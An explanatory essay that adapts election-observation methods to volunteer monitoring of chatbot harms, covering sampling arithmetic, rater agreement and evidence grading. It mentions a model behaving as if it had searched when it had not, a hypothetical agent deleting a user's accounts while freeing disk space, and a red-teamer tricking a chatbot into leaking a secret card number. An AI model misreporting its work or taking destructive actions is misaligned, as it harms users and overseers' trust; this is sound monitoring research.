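Nobody is going to read 200,000 conversations a week, so the organisers need software to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose the software catches every harmful conversation and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag the two harmful conversations and about 2,000 others. At five minutes each, checking them all will take about 167 hours a week.

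The organisers can't solve this problem by subtracting the expected false alarms from the total. If they assume the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations but the true rate is 1.1%, they will count 200 extra harms, a hundred times the real number. OpenAI describes the same problem in its own monitoring and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

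A second check with the same 1% error would reduce the 2,000 false alarms to 20 if its errors were independent of the first check's. That is doubtful when both checks are AI models, because both could easily misclassify a horror story about a poisoning as a real case. Each check also loses some real cases. Sharma and colleagues used a cheap model to discard irrelevant conversations before a stronger one rated the rest, and the first step kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. Losing a tenth matters little when there are thousands of cases, but it is a serious loss for a panel that finds only two a week.

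Human reviewers don't settle every case either. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge ChatGPT's replies in serious mental-health conversations, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

### Harm concentrated in a few users

So far the arithmetic has treated every conversation as equally risky. Suppose instead that only one user in 10,000 is at risk, and that one in ten of this person's conversations goes wrong. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but the panel of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such user, and its organisers could then collect data for years without seeing a harmful conversation. If the panel does contain one at-risk user, they will collect about 100 harmful conversations a year, all from the same person. To have a 95% chance of including at least one at-risk user, the panel needs 30,000 members. Running a smaller panel for longer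 does not raise that chance.

Sehgal and colleagues found a pattern nearly as lopsided. They matched donated ChatGPT histories to records from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to see how often participants had used ChatGPT to answer for them. Among 712,930 submissions by 408 people, 7,100 (1.00%) involved such help, and 21 people made 64% of those. The 95% interval, which allows for clustering by person, runs from 0.72% to 1.32%. If every submission had been independent, it would have been about 0.98% to 1.02%. The 712,930 submissions were therefore about as informative as 4,200 independent ones. The study measured users' behavior rather than a fault in ChatGPT, but harms that depend on a vulnerable user probably cluster in the same way.

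Organisers also have to consider how vulnerability affects who joins. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 users of the companion service Character.AI who donated their chats with others who did not. Donors were more likely to be single and to confide in the chatbot, and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. A panel could therefore overstate some harms. The study corrects for this with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can only include factors that researchers measured.

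### What panels have collected so far

Researchers built panels of this kind for social media first. The Markup's Citizen Browser project paid people to share what Facebook showed them. Participants in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) installed a browser extension that saved selected pages as they would have appeared in their browsers. Mozilla also gave volunteers an extension for reporting YouTube recommendations they regretted, though this was closer to open reporting than to a panel.

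The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* describes a longer-running panel of US adults, who have shared their online activity since 2022 through browser extensions, phone apps and surveys. The panel loses roughly 21% of its members a month on average, according to the observatory's slides. If that rate held and nobody replaced those who left, fewer than 60 of every 1,000 members would remain after a year. The panel also has too few Hispanic people, older adults and people who did not finish high school, and it includes many professional survey takers.

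A panel with known chances of selection is statistically better but smaller. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed about 2.5 million page visits by 900 US adults in March 2025. Pew can weight the members of such panels to resemble the population, although it does not invite households that had no internet before they were recruited. About half of the 900 adults visited no page mainly about AI that month, so a general panel has to be large to include many regular chatbot users.

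Panels that record chatbot use mostly recruit through websites for paid online work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants exported their ChatGPT histories with OpenAI's download button and received pay in line with the local minimum wage. The 1,252 people supplied 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health. The 300 participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used their right under European data law to obtain a copy of their records, and received $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey.

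A panel the size of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's yields thousands of examples of a problem that affects a fifth of health conversations. The histories also record which model wrote each reply, so the researchers could compare versions. They found that the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It's hard to say what this means for ChatGPT's users in general, because the participants were whoever accepted the job, and people may have asked riskier questions as the models improved. An AI model also rated the conversations. One of the researchers read 128 that it had marked as high-risk and found a specific failure in each, but this check doesn't show how many high-risk conversations the model missed.

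Commercial panels are larger. MFour (2026), a market-research company, announced that its American members had supplied more than a million ChatGPT conversations between 20 April and 11 May 2026. That is about 320,000 a week, enough for a 95% chance each week of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, if harms are spread evenly. MFour collects the conversations for brands that want to know how consumers use AI, but the volume suggests that recruitment alone wouldn't prevent a panel of the necessary size. Academic researchers have started to pool their data. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which combines seven collections of conversations that users had agreed to share.

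A very small collection of chats can still show how a harm develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Because every participant reported harm, the chats can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

### Privacy and consent

The results form on a polling station's door is public, but a chat history may contain years of someone's illnesses, quarrels and work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore had a program remove names and email addresses on the participant's own computer before anything was uploaded. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health-privacy risks in the same histories, adds that generic markers replaced the names of people and locations. This helps, but an unusual illness and an unusual job can together still identify someone.

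A volunteer also can't consent for other people. In Nigeria, 11% of the women's health conversations in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data concerned a dependant, such as a child.

Members need to be able to stop sharing, but this biases the sample. *Exposed* (2025) describes a YouGov browsing panel whose members can pause or uninstall the tracking software at any time. Members will probably pause sharing for the conversations they would least like a stranger to read, and those may well be the ones most likely to go wrong. A larger panel doesn't fix this bias, which resembles the one caused by the missing rural polling stations.

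Asking people for old conversations avoids part of the problem, because they had them before they knew anyone would look. But many refuse. Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to share their Prolific records too, and only 425 (55%) agreed. Those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is mildly reassuring. By comparison, election groups now often get data from over 98% of their sampled stations.

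### Checking a provider's published rate

The closest equivalent to an official election result is a rate that a provider publishes about its own system. Besides the 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even the smallest of these percentages represents many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.07% of 900 million is 630,000.

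These rates describe users' distress, not how often ChatGPT replied badly, which is the important number for observers. OpenAI reports that an update reduced bad replies by 65% to 80% but does not give the starting rate, so there is no official rate to check.

A panel could try to check OpenAI's rates of distress. At its rate of 0.07%, a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include about seven with signs of psychosis or mania. If observers found seven, their 95% interval would be about 0.03% to 0.14%, so they could detect an error in OpenAI's figure only if it was off by a factor of two or more. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 137,000 users. False alarms are also more common when observers count users rather than conversations. If each user has 20 conversations a week and software wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it would flag 18% of harmless users at least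 once that week.

Both sides would also need to measure the same thing. OpenAI warns that for conditions this rare, small differences in method can change the figures significantly. Outsiders would need its written definitions, the error rates of its screening software, the dates covered, and a list of the accounts it counted. Without these, nobody could tell whether a mismatch came from a false figure or a different definition of mania.

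Comparing records one by one would be cheaper. Panel members could export their conversations and authorise OpenAI to release the labels its software gave those conversations. Clinicians could then read a sample to check the labels. CCMG did something similar in Zambia when it compared individual polling stations' results with the tally centre's records. The panel wouldn't have to represent all users, because the comparison tests only the labels. It would not show whether OpenAI had left conversations out of the total, and it would depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

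Published rates for agents are even harder to check. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding tasks inside the company over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation raised the most serious alert. OpenAI compared the alerts with employees' own reports, which outsiders don't have, and found that the monitor had caught everything employees reported.

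### Getting more out of a small sample

Volunteers can measure how often users get into a risky situation, and repeated tests can measure how often the system fails in it. Multiplying the two gives the rate of harm. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone who wants to stop taking medication, and the chatbot answers dangerously in one of every 100 such conversations. In a week, the panel of 10,000 would supply 200 conversations about stopping medication, with only two dangerous answers among them. Testers who replayed each of the 200 conversations 100 times would expect 200 dangerous answers.

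Williams and colleagues forecast the behaviour of new OpenAI models by taking conversations with earlier models, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million real conversations, including those used to check the forecasts after release. Most of the forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI measured after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real product, which an outsider would find even harder to copy.

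Outsiders can try the method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, and the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Public data is therefore useful to people without access to the logs, although it wouldn't help with the rarest disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a million of OpenAI's own.

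Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses. A prompt that gets a safe answer today may have a small chance p of getting a dangerous one. They estimate p for each test prompt and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then among the riskiest prompts

log S ≈ aψ + b

where a and b are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a larger number of prompts. Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, which is exactly what an outsider without a sampling frame can't confirm.

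Other researchers make the harm more common on purpose and then correct for it. They alter the model so that it misbehaves often, collect k replies, and calculate

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ hᵢ · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here hᵢ is 1 if reply yᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(yᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing that reply, and q(yᵢ) is the altered model's. If one in ten of the altered model's replies is harmful, and each harmful reply is 10,000 times more likely than under the original model, the estimate is one in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used this approach to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Ordinary sampling would take 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one case. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one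 in a billion, but on small models and for artificial events such as the appearance of particular word fragments.

Both methods require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use them on open-weight models but not on ChatGPT or Claude. Finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour also remains difficult. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat simply training on genuine examples collected from the original model, and someone has to find those examples first. Yang and colleagues calculate the probability of an event for one fixed prompt, so someone still has to measure how often people send similar prompts, and outsiders need records of real conversations to do that.

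## Training observers and getting consistent reports

A parallel vote tabulation (PVT) combines answers from a thousand or more observers. Unless they all watch for the same things and record them the same way, the total means little. Brothers and colleagues recommend at least one full day of training, in groups of 15 to 20. That is 75 to 100 sessions for 1,500 observers, and it would have been at least 25,000 for NAMFREL's 500,000 volunteers. Observer groups therefore prefer fewer people that they can choose carefully and train properly.

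### From recruitment to election day

Organisers can recruit supervisors before they draw the sample, because each supervisor covers a small area regardless of which stations there are chosen. Observers usually live near their assigned station and can get there before it opens, but where neighbours might threaten them, it may be safer to send someone from another town. Observers may hold political views, but they can't be current or recent party members or work for the electoral commission. Some groups recruit and train 5% to 10% more people than they need so they can replace anyone who drops out.

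Recruiting a mixed group of observers takes extra work. In 2020 Indigo, an observer group in Côte d'Ivoire, expected few women to volunteer in rural areas, so it told its city recruiters to aim for women only. Supervisors phoned the worried parents of young applicants, and Indigo set aside money for childcare during training. Women made up 47% of its observers. The mix of observers matters for public trust, but it doesn't affect which polling stations are in the sample. On a volunteer panel of AI users, the mix of members would affect the sample too, because the sample is made up of their own conversations.

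Many groups have everyone, from observers to data clerks and leaders, sign a code of conduct that commits them to impartiality. The signed code gives the organisers clear grounds for removing someone who campaigns on the job, although signing it doesn't make anyone impartial.

On the training day, trainers first cover voting procedures, the observation form and how to send in reports, then more briefly the history and theory of observation. Observers fill in practice forms and send them to the data centre, and many groups also test observers before and after the session. If one person gets an answer wrong, that person needs more help. If most people in one session do, the trainer is probably at fault, and if the same mistake turns up everywhere, the question itself may be bad. Brothers and colleagues generally prefer a small team of trainers who teach everyone. Training supervisors who then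 train the observers is faster, but the quality varies more.

Most groups then hold two full simulations, in which every observer sends in practice reports at set times. After the first, the organisers explain or drop any question that observers understood in different ways. The second tests these corrections, and groups often invite political parties and journalists to watch it.

On election day, supervisors make sure all their observers have arrived and are reporting. The guide's sample form has six short reports, the first at 07:15, so the data centre learns early who is missing. Observers immediately report critical incidents, such as violence or their own removal from the station, on a separate form. Brothers and colleagues warn groups not to give these incidents too much weight in public statements, because a few dramatic stories can make an election look worse than it was.

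### Turning a vague question into a usable one

A question is reliable if different observers who watch the same event give the same answer, and valid if the answers measure what the organisers want to know. A question can be reliable but invalid. For example, during Georgia's 2012 parliamentary election, people could reliably count the queues outside polling stations, but the queues were a poor measure of overcrowding inside. Long queues formed in Tbilisi, and rumours spread that the stations were overcrowded. ISFED phoned every observer in its sample to ask about conditions inside and found that 97.5% of stations nationwide were not crowded.

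The ACE Project cites a vague question from an early observation handbook, "Are voters identified as prescribed by law?" To answer it, an observer has to know the law, remember every step and decide how many lapses amount to a "no". Later forms split it into questions such as whether staff checked voters' identity documents and whether voters signed the list. Observers can answer these by watching, and analysts can compare the answers with the law.

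The answers also need to be closed, so that observers pick from a fixed list, and the list has to cover every case. If the question is whether a party's agent signed the results form, "yes" and "no" aren't enough, because the agent may not have been there. But too much precision wastes effort. For opening times, Brothers and colleagues use three answers (on time, up to 20 minutes late, or more than 20 minutes late), because learning that some stations opened seven minutes late wouldn't change anyone's view of the election.

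Many experienced groups limit their forms to about 20 questions on procedure, because no observer can watch the door, the voter list and the ballot box at once for a whole day. But a short closed form misses problems nobody expected, so in 2013 Kenyan observers left space on theirs for four more questions. When a dispute arose over rejected ballots, the organisers sent out a new question and the observers wrote it in.

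### How observers err and disagree

Even careful questions leave some room for the observer's own opinion. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) rate the voting at each station as very good, good, bad or very bad. The designers left out "don't know" so that inexperienced teams couldn't use it to avoid deciding. The ACE Project considers overall ratings like this the biggest unsolved problem in form design, because observers have different ideas of how bad "very bad" is.

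On average, observers' ratings of polling stations closely match the specific problems they report. Schmeets (2011), in *International election observation and assessment of elections*, compared the ratings with a score based on 24 problems, such as intimidation or people voting outside the booth. Across 13 elections, the share of stations rated bad or very bad had a correlation of 0.90 with the score. But the same teams supplied both numbers, so a harsh team could have raised both.

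The book also compares teams by nationality. In Azerbaijan's 2008 election, teams of two observers from west of Vienna gave 8% of stations a negative rating, compared with 4% for teams that were mixed or entirely from the east. Western teams were also harsher in two of the five other elections examined. Individual countries showed no clear pattern, and the teams visited different stations, so some of the gap may reflect where the OSCE sent them. The data also can't show how often two observers at the same station disagree, because each pair has to agree on a single form.

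Organisations disagree far more visibly. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, the Commonwealth and the Electoral Institute of South Africa were highly critical, while the West African bloc ECOWAS praised the vote. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Kelley 2012) uses data on 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of which had international monitors. Kelley found many cases in which monitors were too lenient and none in which they invented fraud, so she treats the harshest verdict as usually the most credible. According to ACE Project's summary of her work, intergovernmental groups with less democratic members criticise less democratic states the least. Monitors also react more strongly to open fraud around election day than to administrative problems or anything that happened earlier.

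*Double standards* (Dodsworth, 2018) found that between 1991 and 2012 Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere. By contrast, *Bias in the eye of beholder* (Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve) found that the OSCE's written reports on European elections agreed closely with expert assessments, and increasingly so over 25 years, despite some strategic bias. Better training for observers probably wouldn't fix such biases, because an organisation's leaders decide how to turn thousands of forms into a verdict.

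Party observers have an obvious interest in the outcome, and in Argentina they shifted results towards their own party. Voters there are assigned to polling stations almost at random, so differences between local voters can't easily explain the shift. The closest equivalent on an AI panel would be a volunteer who works for the provider or a competitor. Organisers could exclude such people, as election groups exclude party members, or at least have them declare the connection.

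### A form for AI observers

A volunteer who reports only that "the chatbot gave me dangerous advice" has given the organisers almost nothing they can check. A usable form would need at least these fields:

| Field | What the volunteer records |
|---|---|
| System | The product and provider, the free or paid plan, and whether she used the app, the website or another company's software |
| Version | The model name on the screen, or "not shown" |
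| Date | The date and time, with the time zone |
| Settings | Language, memory, personal instructions and web search; for an agent, also the tools and files it could use |
| Full transcript | An export of the whole conversation with any attachments; for an agent, also its actions and the state of the files before and after |
| Expected result | What a correct reply or action would have been, and how she knows |
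| Resulting harm | None, possible or actual; who suffered it; and any evidence |

The version field will often be blank, or misleading after a silent update. The date is then more useful, because organisers can look for a change in the replies after a particular day. The last two fields, expected result and harm, are separate because a wrong answer may do no harm. If an agent deletes a user's accounts while freeing disk space, the expected result might be that it deletes temporary files, and the harm is the loss of the accounts. In a planned test, volunteers should write down the expected result before they send the prompt, so that the reply can't influence it.

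Volunteers on a panel would complete the first five fields for every sampled conversation, including the uneventful ones, so that the organisers can calculate how often incidents occur. Software could fill in most of these fields.

Questions about the reply need to be worded as carefully as those about a polling station. "Was the medical advice dangerous?" is too vague for a volunteer without medical training. "Did the reply tell the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine or change the dose?" is better, with "yes", "no" and "no medicine discussed" as the answers. A second question could be whether the reply advised the user to speak to a doctor first. Most people could answer both from the transcript, and a clinician would need to judge only the cases with a worrying combination of answers.

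### NDI's guide to generative AI in elections

Citizen observers already have some instructions for monitoring AI. NDI's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, a guide from January 2026, covers three uses of generative AI: fake or machine-made political content, chatbots as a source of information for voters, and AI tools in election offices. For chatbots, NDI tells observers to ask each one the same questions in the same order, and to record the version, date, time, language and exact reply. It also advises testing the chatbots as close together in time as possible, in case one changes.

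The guide's main example is a test by the non-profit Democracy Reporting International before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections. Its researchers asked four chatbots the same 18 questions in English, Tamil and Sinhala. The chatbots often gave wrong or misleading answers about matters such as voter registration and election dates. Answers in Tamil and English were more likely to be inaccurate or biased than those in Sinhala.

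Questions about voting procedure suit this method because most of the answers are plainly right or wrong, but the scoring still needs care. The Sri Lankan researchers gave a refusal 0 points, a false or misleading answer 1, a partly correct answer 2 and a correct answer 3. Averaging these scores would rank a chatbot that refused to answer below one that misled voters, so reporting the share of answers in each category is safer.

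A few trained researchers can do all this from an office, so a large network isn't necessary. A network would be more useful for finding out what people ask chatbots, and NDI suggests that groups use their national networks to learn how citizens use AI. The guide is also limited to elections and is not a general method for monitoring the behaviour of AI systems. NDI explicitly leaves out the effects of chatbots on mental health and learning, for example.

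### What crowds find when they try to make chatbots fail

In public red-teaming, organisers invite people to provoke failures in an AI system. The best-known early event was at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, exchanging about 74 messages each with the models. They tested models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes the event as a competition in which participants tried to get past the safeguards of eight models and expose problems with false information, privacy and harm to society.

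Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes a participant who completed one of 20 challenges by tricking a chatbot into revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Judging this challenge took little training, because an observer only had to check whether the number appeared in the transcript. Deciding whether a reply contains a harmful stereotype is much harder.

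A participant's success at such an event shows that a model can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does. The organisers looked beyond one-off failures in their next challenge, GRT-2, in 2024. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by one of the winners, explains that participants had to find major flaws that were not covered in the model card, the document that describes what a model should do. This was closer to election observation because participants compared the model's behaviour with a written standard. It was also much more demanding, since they had to understand the standard and show a pattern of failures.

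Ordinary users can also find failures without an organised event, as they did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Crowds like these are good at producing examples, but someone still has to decide which ones are harmful.

### How far people agree that a reply is harmful

Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare harms. If two people each labelled a random 2% of conversations as harmful, they would agree on 96% of conversations, but their kappa would be about zero. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly for any number of raters.

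Some studies report high agreement. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), raters reached an alpha of 0.80 when judging how harmful the models' outputs were. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled 198 outputs from phone-operating agents as safe, unsafe or failed attempts. They had a written safety protocol and didn't know which model had produced which output. The 95% interval for their kappa was 0.69 to 0.85.

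Agreement is lower on harder cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts (not replies) that the researchers chose because a safety filter had misclassified them. Most disagreements were by one step on a four-point scale.

How a study settles disagreements between raters can change its headline result. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, two raters disagreed on 143 of 525 cases. Of the cases they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. After another rater decided the disputed cases, the overall rate was 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if a case had counted as harmful only when both of the first two raters thought so, and 40% if one of them had been enough. Agreement was very low for some categories, such as replies that express pity, where kappa was 0.09.

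Exchanges about mental health are harder still to rate consistently, even for specialists. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians. The correlation between two clinicians who rated the same exchange was 0.41. An AI model's ratings correlated slightly better with those of individual clinicians, at 0.49. This doesn't show that the model was right, because any rater who stays close to the average opinion tends to agree with individual raters more than they agree with one another.

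*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results. Three psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across different aspects of the replies, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake would be most serious.

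In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different views of good care. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Their ratings differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues conclude that adding more raters wouldn't solve this. A larger group would give a steadier average, but that average would still depend on how many raters with each view the organisers recruited.

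These studies used different statistics and cases, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the pattern suggests that volunteers should mainly record what a system wrote or did, and that organisers should have at least two people judge the harm independently and publish how often they disagreed. Comparisons between systems may also be more reliable than absolute rates. The four raters of prompts in *DisaBench* differed a lot in how severely they rated, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. If the same people rate replies from two chatbots without knowing which is which, a harsh rater will be harsh on both.

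Organisers could measure the effect of training by adapting the tests that election groups give before and after a training session. They could train a random half of their volunteers and have everyone rate the same new transcripts. If the trained half agreed more with one another, training would have improved reliability. Some transcripts should have a known answer, such as a deleted file or a wrong election date, so that organisers can also check whether the ratings are correct. Where specialists disagree, as the psychiatrists did about suicide, training volunteers to agree would mostly teach them one school of thought.

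## Checking a report before it counts

Even a trained observer can mistype a number after a long day at a polling station. Suppose the 1,500 stations in a sample average 300 valid votes each, and one observer reports 2,140 votes for a candidate instead of 214. If nobody notices, the extra digit raises the candidate's estimated share of the national vote by about 0.4 percentage points. Observer groups therefore check reports at a data centre before analysts use them. Reports about AI systems need even more checking, because strangers may send them and the evidence is easier to fake.

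### A regular form at the data centre

Staff first need to know who is reporting. When observers phoned in their figures, operators verified each caller by a code word or set of numbers, according to NDI's older handbook. Now that most observers send text messages, the group's software has to match each message to an observer and a polling station.

The software then checks for unanswered questions and impossible figures. Brothers and colleagues give the example of an observer who reports 100 registered voters in the morning and a turnout of 120 people later. The 2,140 votes would fail a similar test, because a candidate can't have more votes than the station's total of valid votes. Analysts also plot the stations to find outliers. On the guide's sample chart of turnout, one station is above 100%, two are at exactly 100% and several are near 5%.

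A data clerk then phones the observer to check whether the reported figure matches the official results form. If the observer copied the number wrongly, the clerk corrects it. If the form lists 120 voters at a station with only 100 registered, the clerk must keep the number, because it may be evidence of ballot stuffing.

A search for outliers could easily miss a small mistake, such as an observer sending 241 votes instead of 214. More and more groups therefore ask for a photograph of the official results sheet, which clerks compare with the reported figures. Brothers and colleagues find the photograph especially helpful when there are more than 15 candidates and a tired observer has to copy all their totals. After the election, observers also hand in their paper forms so staff can resolve any remaining differences.

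### A critical incident

Staff can't use arithmetic to check a report of violence. The guide's sample form flags certain answers, such as that officials refused to let the observer watch or that someone entered the booth with a voter. An observer who ticks one of these has to contact the incident centre. Staff at some groups prioritise violence, intimidation and blocked observers over less urgent problems, such as campaigning at the polling station. The incident form can record who took part, who was affected, and when and where the incident happened. Staff will often need to phone the observer as well, because a fight is hard to explain in a coded text message.

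A sensible rule is to act on a serious report immediately but not to publish it until a supervisor or a second source has confirmed it. If the report is false, sending a supervisor to the station wastes an hour, but announcing violence that didn't happen could keep voters at home and give the government a reason to dismiss the group's other findings. The second source has to have seen the event independently, so a party agent who heard about it from the observer doesn't count.

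### Volunteers checking online material

Volunteers can also check material from people they have never met. Amnesty International's *5 Key Takeaways from Live Monitoring the 2020 US Election* describes how more than 60 students working with the University of California, Berkeley, searched social media for signs of voter intimidation and police violence. They collected over 900 items on election day and in the days after.

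The students prepared more than 100 search terms, then worked in one-hour shifts of three to seven people. Some searched, some saved copies in case the originals disappeared, and others worked out where each video was filmed. They entered everything in one spreadsheet with fixed answer options. For important events, such as a rally outside an Arizona election centre where some people carried weapons, they wrote a short timeline with screenshots and the reference numbers of the original items. Amnesty's researchers could then trace each statement to its source.

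The project shows that a large group of students can collect and organise such material quickly. It offers little evidence of how much of what circulates online is true, because the 900 items counted were those collected, whether or not anyone had confirmed them.

### Why reports about AI are harder to check

A screenshot of a chat is harder to check than a video of a rally. The video usually shows buildings and street signs, and other people may have filmed the same event, whereas the screenshot has no such clues and normally nobody else was in the conversation. Anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser before taking the screenshot, and the fake will have the right fonts and layout. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if the user has cropped out an earlier request that the chatbot play a cruel character. Saved personal instructions can have the same effect without appearing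 in the conversation.

If a user reports a chatbot's reply from Monday and volunteers test the chatbot on Thursday, an unannounced update may have changed the system in between.

Repeating the prompt is the most obvious way to check a report, but people easily misread the result. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get different replies even if nothing has changed.

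### What 50 failed attempts show

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot told her to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. Volunteers send the same prompt 50 times and never get that reply, so it is tempting to conclude that she made it up. But if the chatbot gives the dangerous reply in 2% of runs, the chance that 50 independent runs contain none is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The volunteers would therefore find nothing 36% of the time even though the report was true. A 2% failure rate is serious for a popular product. If a million people sent that prompt, about 20,000 would get the dangerous reply.

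The 50 failed attempts still make a rate above about 6% unlikely and should reduce the organisers' confidence in the report. Suppose they initially thought the report was equally likely to be true, with a rate of 2%, or entirely false. After 50 failures, the probability that it is true falls from 50% to 27%. That is a good reason to investigate other reports first, but not to reject this one. Reducing the chance of missing a 2% behaviour to 5% takes 149 attempts. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000.

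These figures assume that the volunteers are testing the same system under the same conditions. If the provider has since fixed the fault, no number of failed attempts can refute the original report. Volunteers should therefore start testing as soon as a report arrives and replay the whole conversation, not only the last message. They should also use several accounts, because a chatbot's memory of past conversations can affect its replies.

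A single dangerous reply shows that the system can produce one, but how often it does so remains very uncertain. One dangerous reply in 50 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of 0.05% to about 11%. Volunteers also need to decide on the number of attempts beforehand and report all of them. Otherwise someone could try 500 times, get one dangerous reply and present it as typical.

### Grades of evidence

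Organisers will have to compare reports backed by very different evidence. The scale below is a new proposal, not an established standard. It has a partial precedent in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported harms involving AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification scheme that separates known technical causes of an incident from those that are only likely or possible.

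| Grade | Evidence | What it adds | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare claim | A lead that volunteers can test | The user may have misremembered or invented it |
| 2 | Screenshot | The exact wording, and sometimes a date or model name | The user may have edited or cropped it |
| 3 | Shared transcript | The whole conversation, ideally on the provider's own website | Saved instructions and memory may be missing |
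| 4 | Repeated trials with counts | Evidence that other people can get the same behaviour, and a rough rate | The system may have changed since the original event |
| 5 | Provider log | A record of the original event, including the version and hidden instructions | The provider chooses what to release |

When a user emails to say that an agent deleted her accounts while freeing disk space, the email is only a claim, and a picture of the empty folder is not much stronger evidence. A transcript that includes the agent's actions would show the command that deleted the files. Volunteers could then give the agent the same task 100 times, using copies of a similar folder, and count the deletions. The provider's log could confirm which version ran the command and whether the user had approved it.

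Repeated trials show what the system does now, while a log shows what it did to a particular user. If a provider says it checked its logs and found nothing, that claim is also unverified until someone outside the company can see the logs.

Organisers should grade the evidence of harm separately, because even a complete log of the conversation about blood-pressure tablets wouldn't show whether the user stopped taking them. They should also judge urgency separately. If someone writes that a chatbot is encouraging her brother to kill himself, the organisers should help at once, even though they have only a bare claim.

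### Standard forms and careful editing

A report is easier to check if it contains the right details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through its website, another company's product or a programming interface. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

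Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a common form, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields and asks further questions depending on the type of flaw. The user can send the finished report to several companies and databases at once, or download it and decide later. This should spare people from entering the same information repeatedly and would make reports from different places comparable. Someone still has to check the evidence, because using a common form doesn't make a report true.

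Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects users who fear the provider or are embarrassed by the conversation, but it may leave nobody to call back. A network could publish reports without names and keep contact details private, so that it could still call people back, which is the most useful check election observers have.

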